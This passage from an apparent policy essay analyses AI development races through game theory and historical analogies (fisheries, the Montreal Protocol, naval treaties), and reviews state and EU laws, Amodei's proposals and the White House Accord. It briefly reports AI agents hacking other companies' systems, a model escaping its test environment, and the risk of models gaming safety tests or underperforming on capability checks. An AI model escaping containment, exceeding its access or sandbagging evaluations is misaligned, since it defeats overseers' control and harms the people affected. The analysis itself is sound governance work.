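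The same restrictions would have punished the first countries to join if the treaty had bound them immediately. The negotiators avoided this by delaying the treaty's start until at least eleven countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. It came into force in 1989, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. Members have since cut their use of the chemicals it controls by about 98%.

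Trade restrictions were only one of the reasons countries agreed to cut CFCs. The US government estimated that the benefits of cutting them far exceeded the costs, so the United States had reason to act even if many other countries did not. DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits in 1986 and was developing substitutes that it could sell. In 1990, richer members agreed to cover poorer members' extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

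Compliance was not perfect either. Around 2013, emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, began to rise. Scientists detected the rise in air samples and traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell again after they published their findings. Some substitutes for the banned chemicals do not harm ozone but are strong greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the members agreed to cut those too.

Members of an AI agreement might refuse outsiders advanced AI chips, cloud computing or access to large markets, much as members of the CFC agreement restricted trade in CFCs. The threat would work best if the members included the main suppliers. However, AI developers have no equivalent of the substitute chemicals that let refrigerators work without CFCs, and a company that gives up a more capable model may have nothing equally valuable to sell. Secret training runs also cannot be detected from air samples,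 as CFC emissions can.

### Fifteen years without a battleship race

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning larger battleships. They signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy in February 1922. It limited the total weight of each navy's *capital ships* (battleships and battlecruisers). The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The five countries also agreed to stop building capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and they scrapped or abandoned many, some of them half-built.

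The pause held, and a further treaty extended it in 1930. Neither the United States nor Japan started another battleship until 1937. Money was short and voters were tired of war, so some of the planned ships would probably never have sailed even without a treaty. But the United States and Japan gave up ships already under construction, and Britain cancelled four it had ordered but not begun to build, which is good evidence that the treaty changed what they did.

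The five states wrote this rule themselves, and no higher authority could enforce it. A battleship took years to build in a large shipyard, so a rival had time to notice a breach and respond. This made the capital-ship limits fairly easy to check by counting ships. A finished ship's weight was much harder to check, and both Italy and Japan built cruisers heavier than the treaty allowed.

Much of the contest moved to those cruisers. The treaty limited each one to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but set no limit on how many a navy could build. Navies soon treated the maximum size as standard. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to agree on a limit. The 1930 treaty limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but only for Britain, the United States and Japan.

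The arrangement ended when Japan, one of the main players, no longer wanted it. Many Japanese naval officers had always resented their country's lower limit, and the government's ambitions in Asia grew. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. The following year Japan began building the *Yamato*, which was nearly twice the treaty's maximum size for a battleship.

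Large data centres, like battleships, are expensive, slow to build and hard to hide. But a company can quickly improve its AI by running new software on the same computers, which a navy could not do with an old battleship. If an agreement limited only data centres, competition might shift to software, as naval competition shifted to cruisers after 1922. Rivals would also have less time to respond, because they might discover the improvement only when the new model appeared.

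### What the successful rules had in common

The table compares the cases on five points that could explain why some rules lasted.

| Case | Could others see breaches? | Who enforced the rule? | Were all rivals covered? | Did the main players gain? | Where could the contest go? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisheries | Yes, by checking landings | Fishery regulators | Within each fishery | Often, though small crews may have lost | Other species and fisheries |
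| Cigarette advertising | Yes, immediately | The US government | Yes, within the US | Disputed | Print and other marketing |
| Hockey helmets | Yes, immediately | The league | New players only | Probably | Almost nowhere |
| Ozone | Mostly, with some delay | Members, through trade | Eventually | Yes, with payments to poorer members | Substitute chemicals |
| Warships | Ships yes, exact weight no | Nobody above the five navies | The five main navies | At first | Cruisers and other smaller ships |

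Outside enforcement did not always slow a race, and it was not always needed. The US government could easily keep cigarette ads off television, but it did not stop the firms from spending the money elsewhere. The navies kept their promise on battleships for more than a decade with no authority above them, but only as long as every major power preferred the treaty to a race.

How much room competitors have to shift the contest elsewhere seems to matter more. Once players wore helmets, they had almost no other way to compete by taking the same risk, and the change lasted even without a rule. Cigarette firms and navies had close substitutes for what they had given up. Members of the Montreal Protocol also had substitutes, but these solved the original problem, and when the substitutes caused another, members could add them to the treaty. Five cases are too few to separate this explanation from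 the others, especially when the cases differ in so many ways.

An agreement can work without covering everyone, but a few outsiders can be enough to ruin it. Schelling uses k for the size of the smallest group that gains by holding back when nobody else does. With five companies and the payoffs of the running matrix, averaged over each company's four rivals, each company gets 2 if all five race. If three hold back, those three get only 1.5 each, but if four hold back, each of the four gets 2.25. So k is 4, and the agreement can tolerate one outsider but not two. That outsider gets 4, so the other four may resent it even though their agreement is worth keeping. Schelling points out that in whaling, the number of ships outside the agreement matters more than the number inside, because enough unrestrained whalers can make restraint pointless for everyone else.

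On these five points, a race between AI developers looks more like the naval race than the hockey league. Only some breaches would be visible. A national government could enforce a rule on companies at home but not on those abroad, and the contest could move from larger data centres to better software. Whether the main players would gain from a rule depends on which game they are playing.

### The attempts that nobody remembers

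These cases are famous partly because their rules had visible effects. Failed attempts often leave little behind except a proposal or an abandoned conference. In 1912, for example, the British minister Richard Haldane went to Berlin to try to end the naval race between Britain and Germany, and came home without an agreement.

Famous cases can make outside rules seem to succeed more often than they do. Suppose one attempt in three succeeds, and historians write about 80% of the successes but only 20% of the failures. Out of 300 attempts, they would describe 80 successes and 40 failures. A reader would conclude that two attempts in three succeed, twice the true rate.

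The fishery research offers a real example of the same problem, because a single case makes higher prices look like a more reliable benefit of slowing the race than the wider evidence supports. After British Columbia introduced individual quotas for halibut in 1991, prices rose by 22% to 34%, and the share of the catch that wholesalers sold fresh rose from 42% to 94%. *Do Catch Shares Increase Prices?*, by Birkenbach, Kaczan and colleagues, found only mixed evidence that prices rose in the same 39 US fisheries as the 2017 study.

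Those 39 include most of the US fisheries that adopted catch shares, successful or not, so their results are a better guide to what a typical attempt achieves. The sample still leaves out Alaskan pollock and several other large programmes because they lacked monthly data. Regulators also did not choose fisheries at random, and may have favoured those where the race was especially bad or where crews would accept the change. AI developers have not been selected in that way, so even the fishery average may overstate how well they would respond.

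## Binding rules for AI developers

Catch shares slowed fishing crews because a bigger engine no longer brought in extra fish. A law that slows AI developers also has to change what they gain by racing. It can put a price on racing, through fines or compensation for the people harmed. Or it can remove the option, by letting an authority stop a training run or a release however much the company would pay to continue. A compulsory waiting period also removes the option, but only until a set date. A ban backed only by a small fine just puts a price on racing, since a company can pay the fine and continue.

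### Prices and blocks

A legislature setting a fine has to estimate how much a company gains by racing, which the company knows better than anyone else. Blocking a model requires an agency to judge how dangerous the model is, and that takes technical tests and people who can interpret them.

Legal liability avoids the first problem, because a court sets the amount after the harm has happened. But a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $10 billion, a tenth of that. Amodei wants AI companies to be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every regulation. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses this passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Both think liability alone is not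 enough. A race may also weaken liability, because courts often judge reasonable care partly by industry practice, and rivals under pressure may all skip the same precautions.

Unlike a fine, a block protects the company that holds back. In the running matrix (T = 4, R = 3, P = 2, S = 0), a company that holds back alone gets 0 even if its rival later pays a fine. If an authority instead forces the rival to hold back too, both get 3.

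Suppose an authority catches each racing company with probability q, independently, and makes it hold back before it has gained anything. At q = 0.5, holding back against a racer is worth 1.5 on average instead of 0, while racing against a racer is worth 2.25, the average of four equally likely results (2, 4, 0 and 3). This reduces the advantage of racing from 2 to 0.75. Because a racing company is fined only half the time, the fine must exceed 1.5 to end the race, compared with 4 if the authority fines companies without making them hold back.

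| Chance of catching a racer | Fine needed to end a race, without a block | With a block | Fine needed to prevent a race, without a block | With a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8 | 5.25 | 4 | 3 |
| 50% | 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 0.3 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

A block without a penalty works only if the authority catches everyone. A company that might escape detection would still try to race, since at worst it would end up holding back like its rival. The block also has to come in time, because halting a model achieves little once the company has used it for months to build the next one.

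### The law as it stands

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts most of its duties on those whose annual revenue also exceeds $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

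New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law because the governor signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to carry out the law.

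The amendments cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original size, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The amended law also omits the original ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have removed an option from companies. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), written before the final amendments, adds that courts may issue orders against violators. An order could at least force a company to publish what it had withheld.

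Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026, which takes effect at the start of 2027. It goes further than the other two by requiring large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. All providers must document their models, with some exceptions for open-source ones. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", and its provider must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act is the only one of the four laws that explicitly grants a power to take a model off the market.

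| Law | In force | Who has the main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | The same | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models, with more duties above 10²⁵ operations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

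### A million dollars against two weeks of sales

A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day. If releasing a model two weeks early raised its revenue by 5% over those two weeks, it would gain about $96 million. RAISE's maximum fine for a first violation is about 1% of that gain, and even the $30 million fine in the original version would have been less than a third of it. If the state won only half its cases, the fine would have to exceed $192 million to cancel the gain.

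The smallest company subject to the full duties, with revenue of $500 million, gains about $960,000 from the same early release, so the maximum fine roughly cancels the gain. A fixed fine therefore deters the smallest of these companies most. The EU's maximum fine rises with the company's revenue. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, it is $1.5 billion, which outweighs the gain if the company thinks it has more than about a 6% chance of paying it.

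But the comparison makes all of these laws look stronger than they are, because releasing a model early does not in itself break any of them. In California and New York, a company may publish its report at the same moment as the model, and if the report is honest and the company has followed its own framework, it faces no penalty however much it rushed. It can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California can fine a large developer for breaking its framework, which gives the company's promises some legal force but also gives the company a reason to promise little.

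These laws mostly produce information, and much of it never reaches rivals. Rivals can read the frameworks and the reports on new models, but the incident reports and the summaries of internal risks are confidential, and California will publish only anonymous totals each year. Companies use their newest models internally to build the next ones, so rivals learn least about a very important part of the race.

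California's definition of an incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Otherwise, a model's misbehaviour counts only if it leads to a catastrophe or if the model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of one. An escape like the one OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its agents hacked into other companies, might not qualify if nobody was hurt.

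Disclosure can still help companies that interact repeatedly, because restraint is easier to sustain when they are more likely to detect a defection. But disclosure alone doesn't make racing unprofitable in a single play of the game.

Regulators may gain more from disclosure than rivals do. According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the case for the transparency laws was that nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have imposed pointless work and missed the real risks. Anthropic supported all three state laws for this reason. By mid-2026 Amodei thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules, and he proposed requiring tests for four kinds of risk and giving the government power to block releases.

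### Amodei's outline for a federal law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes five principles for legislation. They go further than the earlier proposal, mainly because they would let the government block training as well as release. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) calls the result "something close to a license to train".

| Principle | What companies would face | What it changes in the game |
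|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally | Information |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed third parties, with a power to block training or release | Permitted moves |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside inspectors with the access an employee has | Information and the odds of detection |
| Speed limit | A wait before a much stronger model may help build the next | Permitted moves, for a time |
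| Pacing the frontier | No training or release past set levels of capability without matching safeguards | Permitted moves and the reward for safety work |

The newest idea, the speed limit, is aimed at *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models build better models with less and less human involvement. Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), although Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for itself. If each generation has to wait before it can work on the next, a 90-day wait allows at most about four successive generations a year, a 60-day wait about six and a 14-day wait about 26.

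The wait delays a company's research by less than its full length, because the company can keep using older models. The Straits Times reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Suppose a company's current model doubles the speed of its research and a new one would multiply it by 2.5. During a 90-day wait, the company does work that would have taken 72 days with the new model, so it loses 18 days. If the new model would multiply the speed by four, the company loses 45 days. The rule therefore delays research fairly little while self-improvement is slow, and delays it more as self-improvement speeds up.

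However, the temptation to break the rule grows at the same rate. Amodei writes that the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A secret gain of 45 days would be a large part of such a lead. Quarterly reports, like California's, could arrive after the wait was over, so a speed limit needs inspectors inside the company or automatic records of which models its researchers use. It also needs a penalty larger than the value of the days gained.

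Of the five principles, the powers to block would do most to change the equilibrium. Risk assessments alone would not change each company's best choice in a single play, and inspectors would matter mainly by making the threat of a block or a fine credible. With inspectors and the powers to block in place, a company could hold back without expecting a rival to gain much by racing.

Pacing frontier development could also change what the companies compete over. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes two approaches Amodei considered: limiting the computing power that companies spend on research, and blocking models whose safeguards have not kept up. Amodei prefers the second because it rewards safer technology. The company that finishes its safety work first is the first allowed to continue, whereas better safeguards gain a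 company nothing under a limit on computing power.

That only works if the agency can tell good safeguards from safeguards that merely pass its tests. Companies would have reason to train models to do well on those tests, or to measure dangerous abilities half-heartedly. An agency with this much discretion could also favour some companies over others, so Amodei asks for a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions.

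### When sanctions slow the wrong race

A rule can also prevent racing that would have been worth the risk. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race between two teams for a large prize. In each round, a team either takes safety precautions, which cost money, or skips them and moves s times as fast. If the winner skipped them in every round, it loses everything with probability p. The teams belong to a population whose members tend to copy whoever does best.

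Take s = 1.5 and a prize so large that other income hardly matters. If two careful teams average 1 each per round, two racing teams average 1.5(1 − p), because they reach the prize sooner but may lose it. A racing team that meets a careful one always wins, so it averages 3(1 − p) and the careful team gets almost nothing. These payoffs produce a different game at each level of risk:

- Below 33%, the game is a deadlock, and both teams do better if both race.
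- Between 33% and 67%, it is a prisoner's dilemma.
- Between 67% and 78%, it is a stag hunt, but racing is risk dominant and the population mostly races.
- Above 78%, careful development spreads without help.

Han and colleagues treat the whole range from 33% to 78% as the dilemma that calls for intervention. Adding teams that play tit for tat does not help in this model, because there is only one prize and such a team has already fallen behind by the time it responds.

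The model then lets careful teams slow down a rival that raced in the previous round, though doing so also slows them down. If punishment slows both teams equally, it has to be severe. The model's equations imply that cutting both teams' speed by three quarters of the racer's speed lowers the upper end of the dilemma from 78% to about 56%. A cut large enough to stop both teams removes the dilemma, but then neither reaches the prize while the two are facing each other. Punishment works much better when it slows the racer a lot and the punisher only a little, and it then greatly reduces racing within the range where racing is harmful.

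Below 33%, the same effective punishment, which burdens punishers little, does harm. It slows racers so much that the punishers win the prize. Others copy the punishers, and careful development spreads even though everyone would earn more by racing. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

The results also hold if racers sometimes get caught and lose that round's income. In a short race for a huge prize, a round's income is too small to matter compared with finishing first. This supports blocks and waiting periods over modest fines, at least when one prize outweighs everything else.

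But the punishers in this model are rival teams, and a government could slow a racer without also slowing the careful team. The model counts only what the teams gain and lose. At a risk of 20%, two racing teams average 1.2 each and two careful teams 1 each, so forcing them to be careful looks like over-regulation. But if racing carries a single 20% chance of a disaster that also harms the public by 2 in the same units, as much as two careful teams earn together, it no longer has an advantage. For AI that could harm millions of people, regulation is probably excessive over a much smaller range than the model suggests.

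Han and colleagues also tested rewards that speed up careful teams. Rewards did not suppress useful racing at low risk, but within the dilemma they usually reduced harmful racing less than punishment did. Teams that gave rewards stayed rare, because a careful team did better by accepting rewards and giving none. A government could provide the rewards itself, for example by testing the models of careful developers first. Han and colleagues recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and punishment when it is known to be high. Amodei's capability thresholds are also meant to separate high risk from low, since they would exempt less dangerous models.

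### Objections to binding rules

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei shaping the rules of a race that his company is winning, and argues that the industry should not police itself. A leading company may well like a rule that freezes everyone's position. But in a prisoner's dilemma, a leader also has an honest reason to want a rule that binds all the players, so we can infer little about its motives from its support.

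Fixed compliance costs favour large companies. A cost of $10 million a year is 2% of revenue for a company that has just reached $500 million, but 0.02% for one with $50 billion. The state laws reduce this problem by sparing smaller companies most of the duties. Amodei's outline would cover only companies at or near the frontier, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). But New York's amendments replaced a threshold based on computing power with one based on revenue, so a well-funded newcomer with a powerful model and few sales escapes the main duties. In California such a company must still report incidents, but the law's fines apply only to large developers.

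The speed limit could help or hurt the leader, depending on how the law defines a "much stronger" model. If the comparison is with every other model in the industry, only the leader waits, and the others catch up. If the comparison is with the company's own previous model, every company waits and the leader keeps its lead. The first definition would answer Karpf's objection better, but companies might resist it because it would also weaken their reason to get ahead.

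Companies might also move their work to places with weaker rules. A law that applies to everyone who sells in a large market is hard to escape this way, but a rule about training or internal use is easier to avoid because a data centre can be anywhere. Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", which would stop companies from escaping the basic duties by moving between US states while letting each state add more.

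A floor in one country doesn't bind developers in another. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. In the earlier example, each 90-day wait set a developer back 18 to 45 days. Against foreign rivals that never waited, a six-month lead would last about ten generations of models at 18 days lost per wait, or four at 45. A country could therefore sustain a waiting period for a while even if others ignored it, but not indefinitely.

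Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to regulate. Once a company has published a model's weights, no agency can recall every copy or make everyone who has one observe a waiting period, so a power to block a model has to be used before publication. California's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so its reporting duties apply when a company publishes the weights, but the law has little effect after that.

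If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a year, blocking a dangerous ability at the frontier delays its spread by roughly that long. The delay can be valuable if people use it to prepare defences. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further laws.

Rules written for today's AI may also become outdated. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, well below the threshold in the state laws. California's Department of Technology must therefore review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes, which the legislature must pass. Thresholds based on a model's abilities would last longer, but an agency would need staff who can measure those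 abilities.

Fixed fines and waiting periods in a statute can become too weak or too strict over time. A $1 million fine is less of a deterrent as companies grow. A 90-day wait becomes more restrictive as research speeds up, because it delays more progress, and it could eventually hold back useful work along with dangerous work. A legislature could tie fines to revenue, as the EU does, and let an agency adjust the wait within limits set by law.

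## Promises that developers make themselves

Congress has not enacted the rules that Amodei outlined, but Anthropic has begun to follow some of them. If voluntary promises like these can end a race, developers may not need an outsider. The promises take four forms. A *plain pledge* is a statement of intent. A *costly step* is restraint that a company begins without waiting for its rivals to respond. A *conditional commitment* binds a company only if certain named developers also hold back. A *pledge with penalties* penalizes a company for breaking its word.

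### What a promise changes

Suppose A announces that it will hold back. If the companies play the game in the running example (T = 4, R = 3, P = 2, S = 0) only once, racing is still dominant for both, so a pledge alone doesn't change either company's best choice.

In the stag hunt, where R is 4 and T is 3, B does better by holding back if it thinks A is more than two thirds likely to hold back too. So a pledge from A that raises B's estimate from 50% to 75% is enough to make holding back the better choice for B. If B holds back, A has reason to keep its word, because it gets 4 by keeping it and 3 by breaking it.

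The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that such a pledge is weaker evidence of a company's intentions than it seems. Even if A intends to race, it gets 3 when B holds back and only 2 when B races. A therefore wants B to believe the pledge whether or not A means to keep it, and the pledge works only if both companies expect it to.

A step that requires a sacrifice is harder to fake. Holding back alone for one round lowers A's payoff by 2 in the running matrix. In a single play, that sacrifice gives B no reason to follow. If the companies play repeatedly, B can take it as evidence that A is not bluffing. At a discount factor of 0.9, a bluffer that raced as soon as B responded would gain 2 in the next round, worth 1.8 today, which is less than the 2 it gave up. But if B took two rounds to notice the betrayal, the bluffer would gain 3.42 in today's terms, and the bluff would be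 worth trying. A sacrifice is therefore convincing only if it is larger than what a company could gain by cheating before its rivals react.

### Signing only if others sign

Now suppose A and B can each sign a contract that obliges them to hold back if both sign and has no effect otherwise. A company that signs gets 3 if the other signs too, and 2 if the other refuses. A company that refuses gets 2 either way. Signing carries no risk, so neither company has to go first. Economists call this an *assurance contract*. Crowdfunding sites use the same device when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol used it when they delayed the treaty's start until enough countries had ratified it.

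Both companies could still refuse, since a company that expects the other to refuse gains nothing by signing. In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed solving this by having somebody promise to pay the signatories if too few sign. A payment of 0.1 makes signing the better choice whatever the other company does, and if both sign, nobody has to pay it.

With more than two companies, the contract must also state how many signatures bring it into force. In an example with five companies, each company's payoff is the average of its payoffs from the running matrix against its four rivals.

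| Companies holding back | Each of them gets | Each company outside gets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | – |
| 4 | 2.25 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 0 | – | 2 |

If the contract needs all five signatures, no company can gain by staying out, because its refusal would put everyone back at 2. But any one company can block the contract. If four signatures are enough, the contract still takes effect if one company refuses, but each company would like to be the one that refuses and gets 4. If three are enough, companies risk signing a contract that leaves them worse off than the race did.

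The condition removes the danger of holding back alone, but companies would still be tempted to cheat. In the two-company contract, each would gain 1 by racing after both had signed. The contract therefore needs a court, or a deposit that cheats forfeit, to make the expected penalty for racing greater than 1. In the five-company contract with one refusal, the expected penalty must exceed 1.25, because holding back is worth less when one rival is racing.

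| Promise | In a single prisoner's dilemma | In a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pledge | No effect | Can be enough if rivals believe it |
| Costly step | No effect, though it may start cooperation if play repeats | More convincing than a pledge |
| Conditional commitment | Works only if someone can enforce it | Removes the risk of holding back alone |
| Pledge with penalties | Works if the expected penalty exceeds 1 and the rival is bound too | Reassures rivals |

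### A model of agreements with penalties

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, added such agreements to the two-team race described in the previous section. Before the race, each team can offer to take safety precautions in every round. The agreement stands only if both teams offer. A team can then behave in one of five ways:

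- It commits, keeps its word and punishes a partner that cheats.
- It commits and keeps its word but leaves punishment to others.
- It commits and then cheats.
- It refuses to commit and races openly.
- It refuses to commit but is careful anyway.

Teams that commit sincerely race whenever their partner refuses. The population has 100 teams, and a careful team takes about 100 rounds to finish a race. The prize is 10,000, while the two teams together earn 4 a round from the market, and precautions cost 1 a round. As before, racing teams move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, and p is the chance that a team that wins by racing loses everything.

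Open racing dominates when p is low, and committed teams that punish cheats dominate when it is intermediate. When p is high, teams are careful without any agreement. These outcomes are close to the best for the teams at each level of risk, so agreements avoid the over-regulation that comes from punishing every racer.

The payoffs show why agreements do better. If two careful teams average 1 each, two open racers average 1.2 at p = 20%, so teams do better by refusing to commit. At p = 50%, two open racers average 0.75, so committed teams do better with each other than racers do. Committed teams also lose nothing to an open racer, because they race against it. The same racer would have averaged 1.5 against a team that was careful unconditionally.

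Cheats are a problem only when punishing them slows the punisher too much. In one version, punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the honest team soon overtakes. In another, the punisher has to stop completely, so the cheat wins even at half speed, and some cheats survive in the population. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation instead. They also tested an outside institution that punishes only teams that broke an agreement, with similar results. Penalties that slowed cheats less were less effective in the range where racing is harmful.

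The model's results support voluntary membership, but they give less support to the idea that companies can enforce their agreements without outsiders. A company has no lawful way to slow a rival's research, so in practice an outsider would probably have to impose the penalty. Each agreement also covers only two developers. A developer with four rivals can't be careful towards one and race against another, so a single refusal could send all five back to racing. And a team that openly refuses goes unpunished even if its racing endangers the public, whose losses the model leaves out.

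Companies could also promise to share the prize. Han and colleagues discuss the Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal for AI developers to commit in advance to giving society a large part of any enormous profits. In the earlier example with a prize of 50, the companies needed a discount factor of about 0.86 to sustain restraint but had only 0.81. If the winner gave half its gain to the public, the required factor would fall to about 0.83, which is still too high. If it gave that half to the loser instead, the required factor would fall to 0.78, and restraint could last.

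### What companies have put in writing

Several developers have published frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and which safeguards they require before going further. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall danger.

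Anthropic's original 2023 policy promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a narrower promise to delay development if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It now separately lists the measures it thinks the whole industry should take.

OpenAI's clause resembles tit for tat, since the company starts from restraint and relaxes it if a rival defects. The clause protects OpenAI from holding back alone, but OpenAI decides whether a rival has defected, and one mistaken judgement could lead others to relax their safeguards. Anthropic's promise applies when the company is ahead, which is when restraint is easiest because it can slow down without falling behind. In a close race the promise may never apply, because if every company believes that a rival is level with it,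 a promise of this kind binds none of them.

These clauses are evidence that both companies make their restraint depend on what their rivals do. Players in a stag hunt would do this, but players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma who relied on retaliation would write similar clauses. A company in deadlock could too, if it expected a rival to release it from the promise soon. The clauses may also be legally useful, because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, and a company that invokes an escape clause can argue that it has not broken it.

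Plain pledges have a mixed record. In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and by 2024 sixteen companies had signed up. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping the commitments. The average score was just over 50%, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83%. On protecting *model weights*, the files that hold a trained model, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A company that did the work without disclosing it would also have scored zero, so actual compliance may have been better, but undisclosed compliance does little to reassure rivals.

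### From a three-step plan to a White House signing

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. Early in September, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). This proposal for conditional restraint had no terms yet.

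Amodei published a three-step plan on 12 September. The first step is to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and Amodei committed Anthropic to this whatever its rivals did. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. In the third, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. A company can take only the first step alone, and that step does not by itself slow anyone down. Amodei called it the key to verifying any later commitment on pace.

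The heads of rival companies responded the same day. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work, as Berkowitz reports. Altman also said that OpenAI did not have to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he accepted the change would have a downside. These were all plain pledges, except for the promise to admit evaluators.

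David Sacks, a former Trump official whom later reports describe as an adviser to the president, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture". The dare is a poor test of sincerity because, in a prisoner's dilemma, a company that honestly wants a rule for everyone still does better by racing until the rule arrives. But if a company does slow down alone, it gives its rivals stronger evidence of its sincerity than its support for a rule could.

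On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it hacks into other systems
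- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord creates no new legal requirements, although it mentions that laws might follow. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The signatories had already adopted several of the practices, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), so keeping those promises requires almost no change.

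The Accord could still help in a stag hunt, because six rivals publicly made the same promises at the same time, and outside auditors could later verify a stricter agreement. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The Accord could make enforceable restraint less likely if governments treat it as a substitute for rules.

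### Fourteen days and six weeks

Amodei announced two further steps by Anthropic on 30 November. The company had delayed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It was also adding an experimental 14-day wait before each model that advances the frontier is allowed to help improve later ones. According to Amodei, Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company has moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety work.

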